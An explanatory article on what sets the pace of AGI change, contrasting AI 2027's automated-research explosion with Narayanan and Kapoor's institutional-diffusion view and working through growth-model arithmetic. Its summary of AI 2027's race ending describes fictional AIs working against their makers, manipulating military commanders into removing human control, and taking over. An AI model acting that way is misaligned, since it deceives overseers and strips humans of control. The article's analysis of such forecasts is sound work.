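# Intelligence explosion or institutional adoption: what sets the pace in AGI scenarios

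## Two accounts of what sets the pace of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can, though definitions vary. One writer may mean a machine that passes a set of tests, and another a machine that could take over whole professions. Forecasters and military planners write scenarios, often with dates attached, describing how AGI might affect economies, governments and wars. The pace of change varies enormously between scenarios. In some, one technical advance transforms the world within a couple of years, while in others companies and ministries are still reorganising around AI decades later.

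Much of the disagreement about the pace of advanced AI is about what causes it. Some authors point to AI systems that do AI research inside AI companies, while others point to the organisations that have to buy the technology, approve it and learn to work with it.

### From a capability to its effects

A research result changes the world in three steps. A developer builds a capability, people and organisations start using it, and that use shifts wealth, power or the outcome of a war. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates the first two steps. Training the next large language model is invention. Building a better legal research tool on that model and persuading law firms to adopt it is a separate job that takes longer. The effect, such as cheaper lawsuits, comes later still.

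Any of these stages can stall while the one before it advances quickly. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but because most of them used it rarely, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old for this field, but they illustrate the gap between having a tool and working with it. Use may also fail to produce the expected effects. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge AI-driven military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never test a disarming first strike in reality and the rival could hide, move or disguise its weapons. If he is right, an army could adopt AGI completely and still not achieve the victory expected in some scenarios.

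In the first account, the development of AI sets the pace. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to make the next, and capability starts to grow faster than everything else. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think this is possible but call the evidence preliminary. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, a scenario driven by automated AI research, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to critics. The group expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that present arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer apply.

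In the second account, the decisive delay is in institutional diffusion, the spread of a technology into the routine work of firms, agencies and armed forces, which many writers call adoption. The clearest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They divide the second stage more finely than the law-firm example does. They use "innovation" for the making of products, "adoption" for the decision of a person, team or firm to use one, and "diffusion" for the wider social process by which use grows, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws. They expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades however fast AI methods improve, because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment.

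### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; sometimes dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

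Good attached a condition to that last claim, which was that the machine had to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, as in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. It matters for his place in the later debate because he did more than predict doom, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

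The passage is incomplete as an argument about pace. It shows that good machines could lead to better ones, but it gives no length for any step and assumes that the next improvement will not be so much harder to find that the process slows down. Later writers have tried to fill this gap. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a laboratory can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on factories and construction that take years. They list four things that might slow the software feedback loop: ideas become harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as a single large training run, which can last three months or more.

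Research on adoption began with rural sociologists in the American Midwest, who in the 1920s and 1930s studied how new seed and equipment spread among independent farmers. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross found in 1943 that hybrid corn took more than ten years to spread among the Iowa farmers they surveyed, most of whom at first planted it on only a fraction of their land. Everett Rogers, a professor of rural sociology, brought together hundreds of such studies in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). According to *The intellectual structure and substance of the knowledge utilization field*, a citation analysis covering 1945 to 2004, his book was the first to analyse all the known diffusion studies and the first to attempt a general theory.

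A farmer can decide alone to try a new seed, but a hospital or an army cannot adopt a technology that way, because the people who choose it, pay for it and use it are usually different. In 2004, Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed 13 research traditions on how innovations spread through health services. As *Nursing innovation* summarises their model, an organisation's readiness depends on factors such as its size, spare resources, culture, leaders and absorptive capacity, which is its ability to recognise and use outside knowledge. They also distinguished diffusion in the narrow sense, where a practice spreads without anyone pushing it, from implementation, where an organisation works to make the practice routine. In their model, adoption often returns to earlier steps instead of moving through them in order.

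Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly apply this theory to AI, with language models as the invention and an AI code editor as the product. He and Kapoor use electricity as their historical case. Drawing on the economist Paul David, they point out that electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned the building around the production line, and then they had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Software needs no new building, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that availability is still the wrong measure, because even if a free product reaches everyone on the day of its release, people need time to change their habits and learn where it fails. That seems right for ordinary office software, but it is much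 less clear whether it would hold for a system able to reorganise the office by itself.

### Driver, timetable and friction

Three terms make scenarios easier to compare. The driver is the process that an author treats as the main cause of how fast events unfold. The timetable is the set of dates, turn lengths or waiting times that the author gives to events, explicitly or by implication. For example, a crisis game in which each turn stands for a week has a timetable even if nobody names a year. Friction is anything that delays the step from one stage to the next, such as a chip shortage or a missing signature.

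An example illustrates all of them. Suppose an AI company finishes training a new model, uses it for its own research, and on the same day demonstrates it to a defence ministry.

| Month | In the AI laboratory | In the defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers use the model to write code and run experiments. | An official watches the demonstration and asks for money. |
| 10 | A second generation, built with the model's help, takes over within a week. | The new financial year brings the money, and lawyers start on the contract. |
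| 16 | A third generation is at work. | Security staff test the original model before it may run on a classified network. |
| 20 | A fourth generation is at work. | Testing ends, and the ministry looks for a unit willing to try the model. |
| 24 | The fifth generation has been at work for a month. | Two hundred logistics planners are trying out the original model, and a staff college is rewriting a course. |

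In the laboratory, progress speeds up because each model helps build its successor. The gap between generations shrinks from ten months to six, then four, then three. Experiments still compete for chips, and if a full training run takes three months, the gap cannot shrink much further unless researchers find a way to improve models without one.

At the ministry, a chain of decisions by officials sets the pace, and the quality of the model has little effect. The timetable depends on the financial year and the length of the security test, and the need for money, approval and training slows it down. A better model in month 10 does not bring the trial forward, and might delay it if the security staff insist on starting again with the new version.

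Both columns describe the same model over the same two years, and both are plausible. An author who follows only the laboratory will describe four leaps in capability, while one who follows only the ministry will describe a trial in a logistics office. The laboratory is also an institution that has to adopt its own product. It does so quickly for reasons that few other employers share. As Chan and colleagues note, AI research is mostly digital work with many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. The first account therefore depends on unusually fast adoption inside the laboratory.

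The two camps disagree about whether government institutions will ever move as fast as AI laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they will, because much useful knowledge comes only from contact with the world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because each round on real roads had to be safe before engineers could attempt a bigger one. The comparison is good evidence about cars, and probably about weapons and hospitals, but weaker evidence about AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes computing time and doesn't hurt anyone.

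The AI Futures Project replies that a sufficiently advanced system would do the adapting itself. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 article written jointly by members of both camps, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that things would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. The article defines this as systems that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. But Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory could not produce such a system alone, because the system would have to learn through use in the world. The slow second stage would therefore hold back the first.

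### Who writes which kind of scenario

Accounts of an intelligence explosion tend to come from AI-safety forecasters and from researchers in or near the leading companies. Chan and colleagues include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write for policymakers, up to the highest levels of government, and mainly argue that preparations must start before the acceleration does. People in or near the companies see new models early and watch colleagues use them, so they know things that outsiders don't. This experience may also lead them to expect other workplaces to change as quickly as their own.

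Security scenarios come more often from research institutes that advise governments. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, part of an American policy research organisation, addresses decision-makers in government and business. Besides writing scenarios, it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Decision-makers control budgets, purchases and alliances, so the most useful scenarios for them are those in which such decisions change the outcome. That probably encourages authors to give institutions a large part. The two communities share some people and funders. The donors to RAND's AGI work include Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have also paid for research on AI safety.

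An author's profession is therefore not a reliable guide to what they think sets the pace. On the safety side, the AI 2027 team agrees in Asterisk that AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems and build workflows around them. The team adds that the change may begin somewhat before the first strong AGI. Their forecast thus includes a temporary period of slow diffusion.

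Miles Brundage's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues is the counterexample on the security side. RAND commissioned the volume with Perry World House, a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Brundage forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, and he argued that the speed of the race is itself the danger, because rivals in a hurry skimp on safety and security. He had worked at OpenAI, which makes him an unusual security author. But the editors are security scholars, and they placed his chapter right after one by Sarah Kreps, who argues that a long and ambiguous wait for AGI could be more dangerous than a fast, open race towards it.

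## AI 2027, a scenario driven by automated AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents the laboratory side of this dispute as a story with dated chapters. It has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland had ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the others' material to make it readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises in preparation and received comments from more than 100 people.

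AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company a few months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese pursuer. In October 2027 the scenario splits into a "race" ending, in which misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the first big milestone was 2030.

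### From faster coding to superintelligence

OpenBrain decides early to prioritize making its models good at AI research, because a company that automates its own research can get ahead of both China and its American competitors. In late 2025, its model Agent-1 writes code and helps with experiments. Agent-1 then helps build Agent-2, and by January 2027 every researcher manages a team of AIs. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 find the algorithmic advances behind Agent-3, which does the same for Agent-4.

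AI 2027 measures this help with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI than without it. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so a week of research with Agent-1 achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, but excludes progress from using more computing power. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms and more computing power have contributed about equally to AI progress. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, chips are still arriving at the ordinary rate, so overall AI progress is only about five times faster than normal.

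The multiplier on research speed is 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. These speedups are small relative to the AI workforce behind them, because the forecast assumes substantial friction inside the laboratory. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet research goes only four times faster. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, and each is a better researcher than any human, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the multiplier to 50.

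Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, divide the climb into four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
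| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, on the same terms | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly above the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task at a level vastly above the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

In the story, Agent-3 has a multiplier of 4 in March, slightly below the supplement's 5. According to the supplement, a superhuman coder might make coding 100 times faster, but research speeds up much less because somebody still has to wait for experiments to run, discuss what the results mean and choose the next experiment.

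Dividing the years of human work in the last column by the multiplier gives calendar time. Nineteen years of work would take about nine months at a steady multiplier of 25, and less than one month at a steady 250. Since the multiplier rises during the work, Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate the rise, and their median dates for the two research milestones fall four months apart. The calendar gaps stay short because each step in the table takes about five times as much human work as the one before, while the multiplier grows between five and ten times. If the work grew faster than the multiplier, the same method would produce a slowdown, and formal models of the feedback loop depend on that comparison.

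Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in the supplement that their estimates of human work are mostly judgement. Their estimate of four years between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher rests on three possibilities. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, making the gap zero. They give a 55% chance that the obstacle is a lack of suitable training environments, which human engineers might fix in two to five years, depending on how much computing power the new training needs. The remaining 30% is for a scientific obstacle, such as a need for methods that learn from much less data, which they guess would take people about five years to overcome. In their simulation, this first step takes 0.3 years of calendar time. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, an outside group, put it at 0.55 years.

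Later steps are much less certain. The 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Assuming a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the supplement's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% range that extends beyond 2100. AI 2027 puts superintelligence in December 2027, four months before that median.

A high multiplier also uses up the available improvements sooner. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a field where human researchers would run out of good ideas in five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would run out in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. Agent-4 is approaching such a limit by September 2027, and progress continues in the scenario only because Agent-5 has a substantially new design.

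### What the government knows, and when

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described a similar scenario a year earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), but gave the state a larger role. He expected AI to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, the US government to start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and an intelligence explosion to happen between 2027 and 2029. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that national-security agencies have become more involved but that the government has not yet started such a project, and leaves that prediction open.

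In AI 2027, the government is first a customer and later a supervisor. Officials learn of each system early but do little to slow it. When OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret in January 2027, about 250 people know what it can do. According to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, 50 of them are government officials, including 15 from the White House and 10 from the Department of Defense. In February the company presents the model to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. AI rises from the administration's fifth priority to its second. The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but Chinese spies steal the model before the requirements can help.

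The contract requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the process, and most employees are cleared in time. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. Losing these researchers slows the work only slightly because AI already does most of it.

The White House does not fully grasp what is happening until August, when the multiplier is 25. It draws up plans to seize rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. The government then extends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Congress issues subpoenas, but Kokotajlo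 and Lifland think Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop the company. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but it gets no access because OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment.

All this happens outside the research loop and barely affects its speed. OpenBrain does not need permission to use Agent-2 to build Agent-3, so slow officials cannot delay it. The committee's October vote is a public body's first chance to stop the next generation of AI, and in the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

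### How the army and the factories catch up

In late 2026 the defence department begins to contract OpenBrain directly for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the integration. AI 2027 includes this delay even though it gives the department an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which avoids many ordinary purchasing rules, and a DX rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. By August 2027 the armed forces have tried older models for data analysis and surveillance, but they have not put the newest ones into command and control, and the President is asking whether that would be safe.

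In the race ending, that caution is gone about eight months later. By early 2028, Agent-5 is advising most senior officials. It convinces the armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons and offers defences within months. Commanders overcome their discomfort, take humans out of the loop and speed up deployment, while Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. In its plot summary, the AI Futures Project says persuading people is not very difficult, because excellent test results and the race with China have already made them want to deploy the system.

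Both countries also set up special economic zones for factories, where AI plans production and the authorities waive the usual rules. Workers follow instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo and Lifland base this on the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and assume that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

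The scenario removes delays in several ways, some more believable than others. Automation means that losing uncleared staff does little to slow the work, which follows from the premise that AI does the research. Better planning speeds up the conversion of factories, which is plausible, though the factor of five is a guess. But however intelligent the AI is, it takes a government to suspend a building regulation or a rule that a human must approve an attack, and in the story governments do so because they fear each other. AI 2027 even says the plot would still work if Agent-5 had only the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist, so removing these institutional delays depends more on fear of China than on superhuman persuasion.

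Some processes remain slow even after superintelligence arrives. New medicines pass through the American drug regulator at unprecedented speed, but AI 2027 still calls the process "excruciatingly slow". Physical work also takes longer than research. OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, but the AIs take about two and a half more years to build their robot economy and seize power. Part of that time is deliberate, because Agent-5 values a safe victory above a fast one.

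In the slowdown ending, the state has a larger role but also meets little resistance. The government puts rival companies' computing power under OpenBrain's control. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the courts do not delay this because the rival chief executives accept token payments, file no lawsuits and join the management of the merged project. Such cooperation is possible, but real executives might well choose to fight the merger in court for a year.

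### Two bottlenecks, and objections to removing them

Scott Alexander explains the argument behind this plot in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that sceptics expect limits such as scarce computing power to slow AI progress, and limits such as regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow the automation of the economy. If both hold, AI becomes a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including some chip factories, and uses the extra chips to become a little smarter again. This cycle could take decades.

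AI 2027 rejects the first bottleneck, arguing that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. Alexander points out that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. Automated AI research can then produce superintelligence inside a few data centres before the economy has changed much. The automation bottleneck remains, but superintelligent planners are now working on it with the backing of two frightened governments.

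So the order of events matters more than the speed of any government office. If AI reaches superintelligence through software alone, years of slow procurement beforehand make little difference to when it happens. If it cannot, the research loop has to wait for chip factories and everything they depend on, and ordinary institutions are again a main influence on the pace. Alexander's evidence on this point is weaker than it looks, because researchers found those better algorithms while their supply of chips for experiments was also growing. The record therefore does not show how fast algorithms would improve with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland do allow for fixed hardware in their estimates of human work, but they again have to rely on judgement to make those estimates.

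Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that much useful knowledge comes only from contact with the world applies mainly to the later chapters. Agent-5 earns the confidence of the armed forces partly by winning every wargame and simulation, and in 2028 nobody in the story waits to check those results against real-world evidence. Simulations written before the new weapons existed might not accurately predict a war fought with them.

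A further objection draws on James Fearon's point about nuclear weapons, that a state can never test a disarming first strike in reality. AI 2027 has officials in Washington worrying in August 2027 that a six-month lead in AI could leave a rival blind and defenceless, and its list of later weapons includes undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines. By Fearon's reasoning, neither side could trust such a system enough to attack. In the race ending, however, the AIs take over without a war between the two countries, which sign a peace deal in 2029 that their AIs have designed to serve the AIs. Fearon's argument therefore makes the arms race look less rational but doesn't rule out the takeover, although governments that believed him might be slower to take humans out of the loop.

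### How the forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project gave its scenario many dated numbers so that people could check it later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A different way of averaging gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project trusted it less because almost half of the individual predictions concerned computing power.

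The single figure hides large differences:

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leader's margin over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

By one reading, the length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the expected pace. Measured against the originally published curve, which contained an error, it grew at 0.66 times the expected pace. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for the plot, was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. By the end of that year, their new estimate had only reached the level at which the scenario began.

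By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. The technical chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well. The mid-2026 chapter describes the Chinese leadership merging the country's AI research around one company and directing most new chips to it, but the group saw no sign of this. Its largest numerical error was in predicting public attention, since the survey it had chosen showed no rise in how much Americans worried about AI. The group had thus expected governments and the public to react sooner than they did. This fits the second account's view of institutions, but it does little to undermine a scenario in which research outpaces them anyway.

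### What the authors forecast now

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then slightly earlier again. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about one year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

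Their August 2026 update moved these dates a little earlier. It forecasts the "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone than the scenario's superhuman coder. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group now estimates the arrival date from three separate trends: the length of task that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading AI company's revenue. All three gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

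His simplest calculation starts from his estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder to make them 20 times as fast, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. He gets similar dates from the old scenario. At 75% of its pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

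The starting figures are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, but one figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the other is a different kind of average. Employees may also overstate how much the tool helps them. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a study by the research organisation METR, as roughly the lowest believable value for the present speed-up. If the speed-up were that low, it would take about two years longer to reach 20 on the same trend.

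Lifland puts his own dates later than the model's because the model may contain unknown errors and may underestimate how hard it is to obtain good training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also thinks the model is too confident. He lowers its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from almost 90% to 80% by January 2035. For the period after an automated coder arrives, the model now simulates the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest routes to superintelligence less likely.

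These dates take little account of government action. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, the supplement on when the first milestone would arrive, already assumed no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. In August 2026 the group admitted that it had been unclear about this in its later forecasts, and that some members had left out such slowdowns while the supporting documents implied they were included. All its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that halted training for a year would delay the milestones without proving the forecasts wrong.

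## The mathematics of a software-only intelligence explosion

AI 2027 reaches superintelligence quickly because its forecasters judged that AI would speed up research faster than the remaining problems became harder. Chan and colleagues put that comparison into an equation for a software-only intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In the equation, a single ratio determines whether progress speeds up or fades once AI can do all AI research. The equation does not predict when AI will reach that point.

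### The growth equation

Let A stand for software quality, meaning roughly how much a company's AI can do with a given stock of chips, and let E stand for the labour that goes into research. Chan and colleagues borrow a formula that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side of the equation is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because some of them duplicate work or wait for others to finish. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage falls as the easy ideas run out.

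As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this because E then depends on A. Suppose that all progress consists of making models cheaper to run. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the formula gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

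Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Chan and colleagues express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

Companies also improve software by making models smarter, but the formula represents this less accurately. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they admit is questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not match one genius, in which case smarter models would add more to E than the formula implies.

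The automated workforce could be enormous from the start. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so those chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues think the 20 million estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's models.

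### Two runs of the model

Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. These values are averages of the central estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for three subfields of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

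For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the recent pace at which better software alone has doubled the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software quality has risen 512-fold and progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. At ten times the speed, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

However, the estimates of r are very uncertain. For one subfield, the 90% interval is 0.727 to 2.094. The table compares Chan and colleagues' run with a second run, calculated for this reference, at the bottom of that interval. The second run keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, so λ falls to about 0.73 and each doubling takes about 1.21 times as long as the one before.

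| Doubling | Length in months, r = 1.39 | Total months, r = 1.39 | Length in months, r = 0.727 (own arithmetic) | Total months, r = 0.727 (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14 | 9.7 | 34 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16 | 14.2 | 60 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17 | 20.8 | 98 |

The same nine doublings take just over eight years in the second run, and progress ends at less than a fifth of its starting pace. Yet the two runs look alike for most of the first year. After ten months, the fast run has nearly finished its third doubling and the slow run has just finished its second. Telling them apart at that point would require a very good measure of software quality.

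The interval for another subfield starts even lower than 0.727, at 0.380, and at that value the nine doublings would take about 34 years by the same arithmetic. The third interval, from 1.069 to 3.212, is the only one that lies entirely above 1. At its top end, all nine doublings would happen within six months.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. λ is usually assumed to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord follows this convention in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and traces it to a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With λ set to 1 and r still at 1.39, β would be 0.72. The nine doublings would then take about 21 months, and progress would end up less than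 six times faster. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the gap between λ and β determines how quickly it does.

### Why estimates of r are weak

Researchers usually infer r by comparing the past growth of algorithm quality with that of research effort. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that if quality has grown faster, the returns to effort have been strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Both growth rates are hard to measure.

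Ho and Whitfill estimate research labour by counting the people who have published papers in a field. Depending on how broadly the field is defined, this count can leave out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped or include people whose work did not. Existing estimates measure software quality by training efficiency, the amount of computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. But the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running models, and nobody knows whether research improves training efficiency and running costs equally.

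A more serious problem, which also weakens Scott Alexander's evidence, is that past progress in algorithms came while the supply of chips was growing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of computing power and relatively small ones at low levels. If many improvements are like this, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

However, most estimates leave out progress made after the main training run, including better ways of connecting a model to tools, so the true r could be higher. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

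Even a perfect historical estimate might not apply to millions of automated researchers. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. Some problems also have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available.

### Whether labour can replace chips

The equation includes only one of Chan and colleagues' four frictions, diminishing returns. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more researchers over time to keep up the same rate of progress. Automation could supply researchers unusually fast. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, whereas efficiency gains at their current pace would multiply a fully automated workforce by 100 within months or years.

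Their second friction is a shortage of computing power and data. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

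If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing chips, for example through more careful experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however much labour AI adds. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

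Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour and computing power replace each other easily.

Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the newest models instead of raw computing power. This gives an estimated σ of −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

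The two versions give different results because frontier models grew so quickly. The price of a unit of computing fell, but an experiment near the frontier needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. The same purchases therefore look like a switch to a cheaper input in the version that prices units of computing, and like continued spending on an increasingly expensive necessity in the version that prices experiments.

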